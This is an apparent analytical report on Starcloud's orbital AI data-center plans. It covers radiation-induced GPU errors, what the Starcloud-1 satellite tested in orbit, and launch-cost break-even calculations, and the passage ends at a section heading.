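The study also found that faults did more harm while a model was reading the prompt or producing its first token, because errors at those stages can affect the rest of the answer. Layers that condense information into fewer numbers tended to amplify errors, and a few of the scale bits caused the worst damage.

Corrupting the model's numbers, as Huang and colleagues did, doesn't capture every way a GPU can fail. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, worked closer to the hardware. They flipped bits in the registers of an Nvidia A100, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, while it ran six small language models. They sorted the results into three groups:

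- **Masked:** the output is exactly the same.
- **Silent corruption:** the output changes, but the system gives no warning.
- **Crash:** the program stops.

Crashes are a problem for Johnston's argument, because a program that crashes doesn't produce a poem at all. A bit flip in a memory address, for instance, can crash the program by sending it to data that doesn't exist. But a crash is easy to detect, so the satellite can run the request again.

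Silent corruption is harder to judge. Chai and colleagues count any change in the output as corruption, even a harmless synonym. That standard is too strict for a poem but about right for code, where one wrong character can break a program. Code generation and back-office work are among the main jobs Johnston has in mind for the fleet, so his poem is a poor guide to what errors customers would accept.

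Silent errors should be rare. Google estimates one per 3 million inferences, if a chip handles one a second. Its measurements would imply one per 360,000 to 770,000 inferences at 850 km. Most customers would probably never notice, given how often language models make mistakes anyway. Google considers the rate probably acceptable for inference but says that training needs more study, since an undetected error could spread through the model. Starcloud has put off training in orbit, which avoids that problem.

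Software could reduce the risk further. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which protects a critical step with little extra computation. They also propose using checksums, extra sums that reveal calculation errors, in only the most vulnerable layers. A customer with important work could pay to run it on two satellites and compare the answers.

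### Error correction and restarts

A bit flip in stored data can do more harm than one during a calculation, because a changed model weight can affect every answer until the satellite reloads the model. Data-center GPUs therefore use error-correcting memory. A common method adds eight check bits to each group of 64 data bits, which lets the system repair one flipped bit and detect two. Regularly reading through the memory also helps, because the system can repair single flips before a second one lands in the same group.

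Forethought estimates that an H100 in low orbit would have hundreds of bit flips a day in its memory, nearly all of them correctable, and 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable ones a year. Google's tests imply about 3.4 a year, at least 34 times as many. Forethought also cites Google's result as one uncorrectable error per 10 million inferences, or about three a year at one inference a second, which is inconsistent with its own estimate. Google's rate deserves more weight because it was measured.

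At Google's rates, a satellite with 120 GPUs would have one or two uncorrectable memory errors a day at 600 km and between 5 and 11 at 850 km. If each error stopped the whole satellite for five minutes, the satellite would lose at most 0.6% of its computing time at 600 km and 2% to 4% at 850 km. The greater loss at 850 km could cancel out the benefit of the two percentage points of extra sunlight there. But Starcloud could limit most restarts to the affected GPUs.

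The error rate for Nvidia's chips could be quite different. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, nine times as much as Trillium's 32, so particles have more memory to hit, though newer memory may correct more errors. Starcloud's unpublished tests could help estimate the rate for Nvidia's chips.

A latch-up can destroy a chip, and a restart can't repair it. To prevent this damage, the power system has to detect the sudden rise in current and cut the supply within a fraction of a second. This is harder with a GPU than with a small chip, because a GPU's normal current is large and changes quickly, which can hide the rise from a small latch-up.

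Solar storms could affect the whole fleet at once. Forethought notes that energetic particles arrive about an hour after an eruption and could temporarily overwhelm error correction in a severe storm. It counts only a handful of satellites damaged or lost to space weather in 40 years, but most of the satellites exposed in that time did not depend on commercial GPUs. Starcloud could switch off its computers during the worst of a storm. That would prevent wrong answers and most latch-ups, but customers would lose service from many satellites at once, and few others would be running to take over the work.

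## What Starcloud-1 tested in orbit

All of Starcloud's flight results so far come from one 60 kg satellite, Starcloud-1. A Falcon 9 rocket launched it from Cape Canaveral at 05:09 UTC on November 2, 2025, and released it 74 minutes later, according to *STARCLOUD-1* by SatNOGS, a network of volunteers who listen to satellites by radio. It was one of 18 payloads on the rocket, Payload reported.

Starcloud-1 has five Nvidia GPUs, though Johnston told Sequoia Capital that "the H100 is the one that gets the press." Data Center Frontier calls the satellite a single-GPU system, presumably because it counts only the H100. At least one of the other four was an A6000, a workstation GPU that draws up to 300 watts. It failed during launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*. Starcloud has not identified the other three. If the satellite has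 about 1 kilowatt of power, it could not have run all five GPUs at full power at once.

### A different orbit from the planned fleet's

In early November 2026, Starcloud-1 was between 496 and 502 km up at an inclination of 45.4°, according to two tracking pages, SONIK's *STARCLOUD-1* and Orbital Radar's *STARCLOUD-1*. This is not a dawn-dusk orbit. Satellites that share a rocket usually have to accept roughly the same orbit, and this flight went to a middle inclination.

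At an inclination of 45.4°, the orbital plane turns west instead of following the Sun east. Between the February 28 position in *Spacecraft information* and the May 23 position in SatNOGS's database, it turned west by about 5.4° a day, which matches the precession formula. Because the Sun also drifts east, the plane makes a full turn relative to the Sun every 57 days. It faces the Sun for part of that time and is nearly edge-on to it for another part.

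| | Starcloud-1 | Planned fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | about 500 km | 600–850 km |
| Inclination | 45.4° | 97.8–98.8° |
| Share of time in sunlight | about two-thirds | 96–98% |
| Longest eclipse | 36 minutes | 16–21 minutes |
| Trapped protons, compared with 500 km | 1 | about 2 to 15 times as many |

The figures for sunlight come from the same shadow formula as the fleet's, and those for protons from Forethought's rule for altitude.

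Starcloud-1 has undergone more frequent heating and cooling than the planned fleet would. By November 6, 2026, it had completed about 5,600 orbits, nearly all of them with an eclipse. A satellite in the planned orbit would take about five years to go through as many eclipses. If Starcloud has inspected the data from the solar panels and outer structure, it should already know a good deal about how they withstand these temperature changes.

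The radiation was much milder. By the proton rule alone, a year at 500 km delivers about 9% of a satellite's five-year dose at 600 km, and just over 1% of its five-year dose at 850 km. Inclination also affects the dose, and Starcloud-1's orbit crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly but avoids the extra particles near the poles.

### Storing heat instead of radiating it

For Starcloud-1, engineers submerged the whole motherboard, the GPUs and the power electronics in a phase-change material, which stores heat by melting. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud-1 "can't run that continuously" and that the aim was only to prove the concept. Starcloud plans to use pumped coolant and an unfolding radiator on later satellites.

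A melting solid takes in a lot of heat while its temperature barely changes, as ice does in a drink. Suppose the H100 runs at its full 700 watts for an hour and the material stores 200 kilojoules per kilogram:

700 W × 3,600 s = 2.5 megajoules

2.5 megajoules ÷ 200 kJ/kg = about 13 kg

That is more than a fifth of the satellite's mass for one hour of computing. Running for a day without releasing any heat would take about 300 kg of material, five times the satellite's weight. The method is even less practical for Starcloud-3, because storing an hour of its heat would take 3.6 tons of material, more than the 3 tons the satellite is supposed to weigh.

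Once the material has melted, the GPUs have to stop or slow down until it freezes again. How long that takes depends on how much heat the satellite's outer surfaces can radiate. The next table assumes 13 kg of material and an H100 at full power. "Spare cooling" means the heat the satellite can radiate beyond what its other equipment produces.

| Spare cooling | Time until all the material melts | Time to freeze again | Share of time the H100 can run |
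|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W | 1 hour 10 minutes | 7 hours | 14% |
| 200 W | 1 hour 24 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes | 29% |
| 350 W | 2 hours | 2 hours | 50% |

More material would allow longer runs but wouldn't change the share of time in the last column, because over many cycles the satellite can't produce more heat than it radiates.

Starcloud has not published the real share, the amount of material or how long the GPUs ran without a break. Power may also have been a limit, because the satellite spends about a third of its time in Earth's shadow. Running 1 kilowatt of equipment through a 36-minute eclipse would take 0.6 kilowatt-hours from its batteries.

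The company has not named the material either. Paraffin wax is a common choice and stores about 200 kilojoules per kilogram. It doesn't conduct electricity, so it can safely touch a circuit board, but it conducts heat badly. On Earth, melted wax rises and circulates, which helps carry heat away from its source. In orbit it mostly stays where it is, so engineers often run metal fins or foam through the wax. A wax-based design could leave the chip too hot while some of the wax farther away was still solid.

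Starcloud may have learned something from Starcloud-1 about moving heat from a chip into the surrounding material, but the flight provides almost no evidence about a radiator for continuous use.

The wax probably also kept the chips at a steadier temperature during an eclipse than coolant from a radiator would have, and blocked some radiation. A 5 cm layer of wax has as much mass per square meter as 17 mm of aluminum, and the hydrogen in it slows protons well. If the layer around the H100 was that thick, the chip had more shielding than the 10 mm of aluminum assumed in Google's dose estimate.

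### The AI models it ran

Starcloud-1 started running language models within about six weeks of launch. Starcloud says that in December 2025 the satellite became the first to run "a version of Gemini" and the first spacecraft to train a large language model.

The model described as a "version of Gemini" was Gemma, a family of smaller models that Google lets anyone download. Starcloud's page quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, congratulating the company on "first LLM contact from space" with Gemma. One of the model's early messages greeted the people of Earth as "a fascinating collection of blue and green."

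Starcloud has not published which Gemma model it used, how fast the model ran or how many requests it answered. The Gemma 3 models available at the time ranged from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The smallest can run on a phone, while the largest takes up about 54 gigabytes in 16-bit form, most of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Running the largest would be a much better test for the work Starcloud wants to sell.

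For training, Starcloud used nanoGPT, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's short program for building small language models. The model was trained on the complete works of Shakespeare, according to The Next Web. Starcloud has not published this model's size or training time either, but the Shakespeare example included with nanoGPT gives an idea of the scale. The example model has about 10 million parameters and takes around three minutes to train on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100. Starcloud used more text than the example does, so its run may have been longer.

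At 700 watts, three minutes of training would melt only 0.6 kg of phase-change material, which the cooling system could easily handle. Radiation would also be very unlikely to cause an error in such a short run. At the rate Google measured for silent errors, the chance would average about 1 in 30,000 at most. Starcloud showed that ordinary training software works on a GPU in orbit, but it did not test whether radiation would spoil a long training run. The Next Web reported in August that Starcloud had also demonstrated fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task.

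#### Radar images and military work

Starcloud-1 has done one job with a clear commercial use. By the March 2026 funding round, it was processing data from Capella Space, whose satellites image the ground by radar. A radar satellite builds each image from many echoes, so the raw data take up a lot of space and need a lot of computing. A customer may only want to know where the ships are, and that answer fits in a short message. Processing the data in orbit could therefore avoid most of the transmission to the ground.

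The Next Web does not explain how Capella's data reached Starcloud-1. The test covered the whole service if Capella's satellites sent the data directly, but only the computing if someone uploaded it from the ground. Uploading it would also have used more transmission than it saved. Starcloud has not published how many images the satellite has processed, how accurate the results were or what Capella paid.

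SatNOGS lists wildfire detection and weather tracking among the mission's aims. There is less evidence of military work. Spaceflight Now describes Starcloud as a "defense and space manufacturing startup," but the company's page about the satellite doesn't mention a military job, and the company has announced US government agencies as customers only for Starcloud-2.

### How well the hardware held up

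Johnston told Sequoia Capital that nothing in the H100 itself had yet required a restart. Sequoia published the transcript by March 20, 2026, so his statement covers at most the first four and a half months in orbit. He thought the power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention, but he did not say whether either had failed.

The H100's clean record is good news, but radiation was unlikely to crash it this early. Google's dose estimate, scaled down for a 500 km orbit, gives about 50 to 100 rads a year, or 20 to 40 over that period. Google's AI chip crashed about once every 5,000 rads in the proton beam. At that rate, the H100 would have had less than a 1% chance of crashing, even if it had run the whole time.

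Faults elsewhere were more likely. At Google's rates, the host server would have had a 9% to 17% chance of crashing during the same period, and the chip would have had a 33% to 58% chance of at least one memory error it could not correct. An H100 has two and a half times as much memory as Google's chip, so its chance of such an error could be higher. But all these figures would be lower if the computer was off most of the time, and with Starcloud-1's cooling it may well have been. To judge the record, outside engineers would need to know how many hours the H100 ran and how many errors its memory corrected.

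A single chip is also a very small sample. The method that gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate when ten chips survive gives an upper limit of 95% when the only chip tested survives.

Starcloud should be more worried by the failed A6000 than reassured by the H100's record. Launch shakes a satellite hard, and server hardware has heavy heat sinks and connectors that weren't designed for that. One failure among five GPUs is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%, which is too wide a range to be useful. But even if only 1% of GPUs failed at launch, a Starcloud-3 with 120 of them would lose about one on average before it did any work. Better mounting may solve this, and engineers can test it cheaply on a vibration table before launch. Starcloud has not published what broke or how the other three smaller GPUs are doing.

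In August, Johnston said that Nvidia had invested because of Starcloud-1's flight data and had examined the technology more closely than any venture investor. This is some evidence that the unpublished data are encouraging, because Nvidia knows better than anyone how an H100 should behave. But Nvidia also wants to sell chips for space, and its reported $25 million investment is small for a company of its size. The Next Web noted in the same article that nobody outside Starcloud had verified the company's claimed firsts.

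### Where the satellite is now

Starcloud-1 is still in orbit, and its radio was working a year after launch. According to SONIK, ground stations received 54 frames of data in the 30 days to early November 2026, the latest on November 7. In May, SatNOGS had no decoder for the signal, so its volunteers could receive it but not read the data. The transmissions show that the satellite has power, but not whether its H100 still works.

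The satellite is losing about 1 km of altitude a month. Its orbital period implies an average altitude of about 506 km on February 28 and 498 km in early November. (*Spacecraft information* gives 513 km for February because it measures from Earth's average radius instead of the larger radius at the equator.) This steady fall is consistent with atmospheric drag on a satellite that isn't using thrusters to hold its altitude. Starcloud told the FCC that each satellite in its planned fleet would have a triple-redundant propulsion system for holding its orbit and for disposal.

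Orbital Radar estimates that Starcloud-1 will re-enter the atmosphere in one to three years. By then it would have been in orbit for two to four years, so it will probably burn up before it can be used to test whether an H100 lasts five years there.

| What Starcloud needs to show | Tested on Starcloud-1? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chips survive launch and radiation | Partly | The H100 needed no restart in at most four and a half months; one A6000 failed during launch |
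| AI software runs in orbit | Yes | Gemma answered prompts and nanoGPT trained; Starcloud has not published model sizes or run times |
| GPUs run continuously at full power | No | The phase-change cooling cannot support it |
| A large radiator unfolds and works | No | First test due on Starcloud-2 in 2027 |
| The satellite works in its target orbit | No | Starcloud-1 flew at about 500 km and 45.4°, with less radiation and longer eclipses |
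| The hardware lasts five years | No | One year in orbit by November 2026, with re-entry likely before year five |
| Computing costs less than on the ground | No | Starcloud has published neither the satellite's cost nor its hours of computing |

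## The energy saving and the launch price it needs

Without cost figures from Starcloud-1, the claim that orbit will be cheaper rests on Starcloud's own calculations. Johnston doesn't say that it is cheaper yet. He told McKinsey that computing in space generally costs more today, mostly because of launch. His argument for the future goes like this:

1. Sunlight in orbit is free and nearly constant, so a panel there produces several times as much energy as it would on the ground.
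2. A satellite in constant sunlight needs no backup power, and its radiators do the work of chillers and cooling towers.
3. The equipment that remains is mostly panels and radiators, which cost less than the infrastructure of a data center on the ground.
4. Launch will become cheap enough to leave most of those savings intact.

The physics of sunlight and cooling holds up fairly well. The doubts are about what the satellites will cost to build and launch.

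Starcloud would prefer not to buy the chips itself. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that he wants the company to resemble Equinix, which rents out space with power, cooling and network connections to customers who buy their own computers. (He said Starcloud will probably have to sell computing time in its early years, because nobody will trust it with their chips until it has proved itself.) The relevant costs are therefore those of powering, cooling and housing a chip.

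### The white paper's comparison

In 2024, Feilden and colleagues compared the cost of running a 40-megawatt cluster for ten years on the ground and in orbit:

| Cost | Ground | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million, at $0.04 per kWh | $2 million for the solar array |
| Launch | None | $5 million, for one launch |
| Energy for cooling | $7 million, at 5% of power use | No separate cost |
| Water | 1.7 million tons (no price given) | None |
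| Building or satellite structure | About equal | About equal |
| Backup power | $20 million | None |
| Other data-center hardware | About equal | About equal |
| Radiation shielding | None | $1.2 million |
| **Total of the differences** | **$167 million** | **$8.2 million** |

The table's arithmetic is correct. A 40-megawatt cluster uses 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in ten years, which costs $140 million at $0.04 per kWh. Dividing the $7 million cost of the array and launch by 3.5 billion kWh gives the white paper's energy cost of $0.002 per kWh. Feilden and colleagues called this 22 times cheaper than the American wholesale price of $0.045 per kWh.

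But the paper makes two mistakes about launch costs. It converts $5 million for 100 tons to about $30 per kilogram, when the correct figure is $50, and uses the lower figure to price the launch of 40 tons of shielding, which should cost $2 million. Its table also puts the computers, solar array and radiators on a single rocket, but elsewhere in the paper each computing container fills a whole 100-ton launch, and the arrays and radiators need about as many launches as the containers. With both mistakes corrected, the total for space rises from $8.2 million to $14 million, and energy costs about 0.34 cents per kWh, which would still make orbit far cheaper than Earth.

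The price of the array matters more. Two million dollars for 40 megawatts is five cents per watt, which is close to the price of bare cells. Forethought estimates that complete arrays, with spare capacity for aging, would cost between $752 and $1,198 per kilowatt of continuous power. The cluster's arrays would then cost $30 million to $48 million, and they would last five years rather than ten. The table has no line for radiators either. Feilden and colleagues may have assumed that radiators would cost about as much as cooling equipment on the ground, which is reasonable.

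The biggest problem is that Starcloud no longer plans to build this structure. Forty megawatts would take 200 Starcloud-3 satellites weighing 600 tons in total. Starcloud would have to replace them all after five years, so it would launch 1,200 tons over ten years, five times the 240 tons in the corrected version of the table. At $50 per kilogram, launch alone would cost $60 million.

The white paper's own method can show what launch price the new design needs. Two sets of arrays at the paper's price cost $4 million, so orbit and ground cost the same when:

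($167 million − $4 million) ÷ 1.2 million kg = $136 per kilogram

With Forethought's array prices, the break-even launch price falls to between $60 and $90. Doubling the price of electricity on the ground to eight cents, the figure Johnston now uses, would raise the break-even price from $136 to about $260. Johnston's own break-even price is $500, so he must be counting on a saving that isn't in the 2024 table.

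### The 2026 claims

That saving comes from infrastructure. In 2024, electricity made up $138 million of orbit's $159 million cost advantage over the ground. The only infrastructure saving in the table was backup power, at $0.5 million per megawatt. By 2026, Johnston was claiming a much larger infrastructure saving. He put the cost of infrastructure at less than $5 million per megawatt in orbit. For the ground, he gave $12 million to $15 million in the McKinsey interview and $15 million to $20 million in the Sequoia one. The saving would be at least $7 million per megawatt and perhaps $15 million.

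He told Sequoia Capital that most people overlook this part of the argument. A data center on the ground needs chillers, cooling towers, batteries and equipment to convert alternating current to direct current, while his satellites need little besides panels and radiators.

At $5 million per megawatt, a Starcloud-3 without its computers would cost $1 million. On Forethought's figures, the array would cost $150,000 to $240,000. The radiator would cost roughly $190,000 to $660,000, after correcting for heat from the Earth. That leaves $100,000 to $660,000 for the lasers, thrusters, pumps, shielding, structure and assembly. Forethought puts the general cost of replacing a satellite at "low millions" of dollars. Starcloud's target is ambitious, but a factory building 100 identical satellites a week might reach it.

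Johnston's energy prices are harder to reconcile with one another:

| Price per kWh | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 cents | All-in cost "in the end state," including launch |
| 3 cents | Price in a letter of intent with a customer |
| About 5 cents | Starcloud-3, if launch costs about $500 per kilogram |
| 8 cents | Johnston's comparison price for the ground |

The five-cent figure comes from The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*, and the others come from the Sequoia interview. Even excluding the ground price, the highest figure is ten times the lowest, and launch costs account for most of the difference.

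### What launch adds to each kilowatt-hour

Starcloud-3 weighs 3 tons and supplies 200 kilowatts, so Starcloud has to launch 15 kg for every kilowatt. Five years contain 43,800 hours. At $500 per kilogram:

15 kg × $500 = $7,500 per kilowatt

$7,500 ÷ 43,800 hours = 17 cents per kWh

Eclipses would add less than a cent. The calculation counts the satellite's whole mass, including the computers and their shielding, because the rocket has to lift all of it. Launch alone would then cost about twice Johnston's price per kilowatt-hour for electricity on the ground.

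To reach five cents per kilowatt-hour for Starcloud-3, Starcloud is probably counting only the solar array as energy and the rest of the satellite as infrastructure. At $500 per kilogram, five cents would pay to launch about 880 kg, which is less than a third of the satellite and roughly what a very light solar array might weigh. A company can divide its costs that way, but launching the other 2.1 tons would still cost more than $1 million.

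The bigger problem with the half-cent claim is that half a cent per kWh comes to only $219 per kilowatt over five years. At 15 kg per kilowatt, that covers a launch price of about $15 per kilogram, and only if the satellite is free. Forethought estimates that propellant and ground operations for one Starship flight cost about $2 million, or $13 per kilogram with 150 tons on board, so SpaceX would have to sell launches for little more than that. Even with free launch, Forethought's cheapest solar array would cost 1.7 cents per kWh.

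Johnston did say "in the end state," so he may have had a lighter, longer-lasting design in mind. The 2024 structure was meant to weigh as little as 4 kg per kilowatt and last ten years. It could meet the half-cent target at launch prices up to about $110 per kilogram, again assuming the hardware is free. Half a cent isn't a realistic price for the satellites in the FCC application.

### Where a $500 break-even could come from

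At $500 per kilogram, launch costs $7.5 million per megawatt. Five years of electricity on the ground costs only $3.5 million per megawatt at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, so free energy in orbit would cover less than half of the launch cost. The infrastructure saving has to cover the rest, plus the satellite. Johnston's figure of $5 million per megawatt can't include launch at this price, because launch alone would cost more than that.

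His figures give a break-even launch price directly. One megawatt takes 15,000 kg of satellites. If infrastructure on the ground costs $12 million per megawatt:

($12 million + $3.5 million − $5 million) ÷ 15,000 kg = $700 per kilogram

On these numbers, Johnston's $500 looks cautious. But the sum charges the entire cost of the ground facility to five years of use. A satellite burns up when its five years are over, while a building with its transformers and chillers can house several generations of chips. Forethought spreads the cost over 20 years. This table repeats the sum for different lifetimes:

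| Infrastructure cost on the ground | 5-year life | 10-year life | 20-year life | 20-year life, with 8% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million per MW | $700/kg | $300/kg | $100/kg | $180/kg |
| $15 million per MW | $900/kg | $400/kg | $150/kg | $260/kg |
| $20 million per MW | $1,230/kg | $570/kg | $230/kg | $400/kg |

The last column is the most realistic for a building that stays useful, because its owner has to finance it for all 20 years. Even in that column, the break-even price is below $500. Without interest, the break-even price would reach $500 only if the ground facility cost about $18 million per megawatt and were worth nothing after ten years.

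That could happen. Racks are drawing more power with each generation, and a hall designed for today's may not suit those of the 2030s. Johnston also told Sequoia Capital that the satellites might outlast their planned five or six years, since their energy costs nothing once they are in orbit. But a break-even of $500 requires at least one of these things to happen. A break-even of $200 to $300 seems more likely, even if Starcloud meets its $5 million target for hardware.

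Higher electricity prices on the ground would help Starcloud only modestly, since each extra cent per kWh raises the break-even launch price by about $29 per kilogram.

#### Will the ground get more expensive?

Johnston expects building data centers on the ground to keep getting more expensive because builders have already used the easy sites. He argues that each additional satellite should cost less than the last as production and launches increase. He told Sequoia Capital that the rising price of land with permits could push the break-even launch price close to $1,000 per kilogram.

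Land would add another $500 per kilogram only if the cost of a site rose by $7.5 million per megawatt. Forethought estimates that solar-powered data centers need 5 to 10 hectares (about 12 to 25 acres) per megawatt, so land would have to rise by $300,000 to $600,000 an acre. American farmland averages a little over $4,000 an acre, and an owner can sell the land afterward. Scarce permits could make a few sites that valuable, especially near cities, but a developer who wanted only solar power would build in a less populated area.

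### Other estimates of the break-even price

Independent estimates are mostly lower than Johnston's, though they don't all compare the same things:

| Estimate | Launch price per kg | What costs the same at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston, 2026 | $500 | Orbital and ground computing |
| Forethought, 2026 | $250 | Solar power in orbit and off-grid solar with gas backup |
| Google, 2025 | $200 | Launch, per year of use, and a ground data center's electricity |
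| Forethought, 2026 | $100 | Orbital and ground data centers, with all costs included |
| Forethought, 2026 | $50 | Solar power in orbit and the cheapest power on the ground |

In its paper on Project Suncatcher, Google projects that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if they keep dropping as the industry launches more. Google has its own plans for orbit, so it has no obvious reason to be pessimistic. At that price, launching Starcloud-3 would add 6.8 cents per kWh, a little less than Johnston's price for electricity on the ground. Savings on infrastructure would still have to cover the cost of the satellite itself.

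Forethought's $250 is about power alone. To supply one kilowatt around the clock, it assumes an array like those on SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellites, which would weigh 17.56 kg and cost $1,198. A ground plant with solar panels, 12 hours of batteries and a gas turbine would cost $5,590. The two are equal when:

($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 kg = $250 per kilogram

With the lightest array that Forethought considers, the same calculation gives about $570. Johnston may have arrived at $500 in a similar way, because he told Sequoia Capital that it was the point where launch costs less than the land, batteries and extra panels that solar power needs on the ground.

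Johnston's case is strongest against a ground plant that uses no gas. Forethought estimates that such a plant costs $20,307 per kilowatt, more than two-thirds of it for batteries. Orbital solar power would cost less at launch prices up to about $1,090. Gas turbine manufacturers have backlogs of several years, so some builders may have to choose between a gas-free plant and orbit, but most who can get a turbine will use one.

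Like Johnston's $500, Forethought's $250 has the weakness of spreading the full cost of the ground plant over only five years, although solar panels last for decades. Spreading it over 20 years at 8% interest lowers the threshold to about $60 with the Starlink array and $180 with the light one. The longer period explains most of the gap between Forethought's $250 and its other figure of $50, which compares orbit with the normal lifetime cost of power on the ground.

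The $100 figure is the most relevant to Starcloud because it covers the whole data center, including an allowance for chips that fail and can't be replaced. It is a fifth of Johnston's figure. Forethought also found Starcloud's published cost estimates too optimistic, though it said the company might have engineering tricks that Forethought didn't know about.

### Starship at the end of 2026

All these prices are well below the current launch price, which Forethought put at roughly $1,500 per kilogram in May 2026. At that price, launching one Starcloud-3 would cost $4.5 million, or 51 cents for every kilowatt-hour it supplied. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud is "a terrible business" if launch prices don't come down.

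Starship has since reached orbit. It first did so on September 28, on its fourteenth flight, and released its first Starlink V3 satellites there, as Wall reported in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026). The fifteenth flight took off on November 13 and released 26 more satellites, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026).

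SpaceX had planned to catch both stages of that rocket at the launch site. The booster, or lower stage, instead came down in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, according to AsiaOne's *SpaceX's Starship soars into orbit after double catch thwarted* (2026). But SpaceX caught the upper stage when it returned the next day, Jewett reported in *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (2026). The company had caught boosters before and had already reflown one.

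Catching the upper stage is a big step toward cheap launch because that stage goes to orbit and takes the worst of the heat on the way back. The next issue is how much repair it needs. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem for Starship. The Next Web reported that in August he expected to fly an upper stage for a second time at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Forethought estimated what a launch would cost SpaceX at different levels of reuse. It assumed that building a Starship costs $90 million, of which $60 million is for the booster, and that each flight costs another $2 million to $5 million to operate. If each stage flies ten times, a flight costs $6 million for the booster, $3 million for the upper stage and $5 million for operations. That is $14 million for 150 tons, or $93 per kilogram. The last column below applies the results to Starcloud-3:

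| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost to SpaceX per kg | Launch cost per kWh for Starcloud-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $475 | 16 cents |
| 10 | 1 | $228 | 8 cents |
| 10 | 10 | $93 | 3 cents |
| 25 | 25 | $51 | 1.7 cents |
| 100 | 100 | $19 | 0.7 cents |

By this estimate, SpaceX could launch for less than $500 per kilogram even if it threw away the whole rocket every time. Forethought's figure of $100 per kilogram requires both stages to fly about ten times. That seems achievable given that SpaceX typically flies a Falcon 9 booster around 15 times and has flown one 33 times, though no one has yet reused an upper stage that much.

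Starcloud's price will be higher than the numbers in the table, for two reasons. The first is that a rocket can carry less to a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km or above than to a low orbit near the equator, because it has to climb higher and gets no help from Earth's rotation. Johnston's plan to put 50 satellites on each Starship already uses the full 150 tons. The white paper assumed 100 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit. At that payload, Starship could carry only 33 satellites, and the $93 would become $140.

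The second reason is that these are SpaceX's costs, and SpaceX can charge what it likes until it has a serious rival. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that SpaceX was building a launch monopoly that would be one of the most entrenched monopolies of all time. He thinks a competitor needs a reusable upper stage to come close to SpaceX's price, and that developing one takes five to ten years. The Next Web reported that, as of August, Blue Origin still didn't know why its New Glenn rocket had exploded, and Rocket Lab's Neutron hadn't yet reached the launch pad. One of Starcloud's rivals had decided there weren't enough rockets and raised $275 million to build its own.

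SpaceX also has its own uses for Starship. According to Deutscher, it plans to start mass-producing its AI1 computing satellite as early as the end of 2027. Every launch it sells to Starcloud is one it can't use for AI1. Starcloud set aside part of its August funding to reserve launches, but it has not said whether it has a Starship contract or what one would cost.

The date of the first commercial payloads is uncertain too. In the Sequoia interview, published in March, Johnston expected them in mid to late 2028. In May he told SpaceNews it would be 2029 or 2030, assuming a wait of 18 to 24 months after the first Starlink V3 satellites flew. Those satellites flew in September, a few months earlier than he had predicted, so the same wait would end between March and September 2028. His later dates may therefore be slightly pessimistic, as long as SpaceX sells launches to other companies as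 soon as it can.

### What customers have agreed to

Starcloud's largest announced agreement is the 10-gigawatt deal with Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI. Johnston did not give SpaceNews a price or say whether Crusoe has to buy the power if it arrives late or costs more than expected.

Putting 10 gigawatts in orbit would take 1,000 Starship launches, each carrying 50 satellites. Forethought reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration's site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year in total, so Starcloud would need every one of them for almost seven years. By then the first satellites would have reached the end of their lives. Launching the 10 gigawatts once would cost $75 billion at $500 per kilogram, or $15 billion at $100. Starcloud has raised $450 million so far. The agreement is good evidence that a large builder would like cheap power from orbit, but not much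 evidence that Starcloud can supply it.

Crusoe will also be an early customer for cloud computing on Starcloud-2, according to Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation*. This much smaller deal may be more informative in the near term.

Johnston has not named the customer that signed the letter of intent at three cents per kWh. Such letters usually don't commit either side to a purchase. At that price, a Starcloud-3 would earn about $263,000 from energy in five years, while launching it at $500 per kilogram would cost $1.5 million. The launch price would have to fall to about $88 per kilogram for the energy revenue to cover the launch, and that would leave nothing to pay for the satellite.

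Starcloud would therefore have to charge separately for housing the customer's chips, as data centers on the ground often do. To recover $5 million for hardware and $7.5 million for launch, it would need about $2,240 per kilowatt each year on top of the three cents. A low energy price can look attractive in a letter of intent even if the customer would pay most of the cost through the housing charge.

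Processing data for other satellites, at 100 to 1,000 times the normal price, is a very different business. Johnston explained the demand to Sequoia Capital with the example of a radar satellite that collects 5 gigabytes of data a second. Its radio link might send 1 gigabit a second, and only while the satellite passes over a ground station. One second of radar data takes 40 seconds to send, so operators throw away or never use about 90% of what they collect.

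At those prices, the launch cost hardly matters. Suppose a GPU rents for $2 an hour on the ground and a Starcloud-2 satellite carries five of them. At 100 times that price, the GPUs would earn almost $9 million a year if they were always busy. Launching half a ton at $1,500 per kilogram would cost $750,000.

Keeping them busy is the hard part, since Johnston describes this market as much smaller. He told Sequoia Capital that if Starship were late, Starcloud could support itself with such work for two or three years by launching more satellites like Starcloud-2. But those satellites would need Falcon 9, which SpaceX plans to retire in 2028.

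## Chip failures and the total cost of computing

The cost comparisons so far leave out the chips, because a data center needs them wherever it is. Leaving them out is fair only if a chip does as much work in orbit as on the ground. Chips cost so much more than electricity that a modest difference in how long they last could outweigh the savings from free sunlight.

### Why electricity is a small part of the bill

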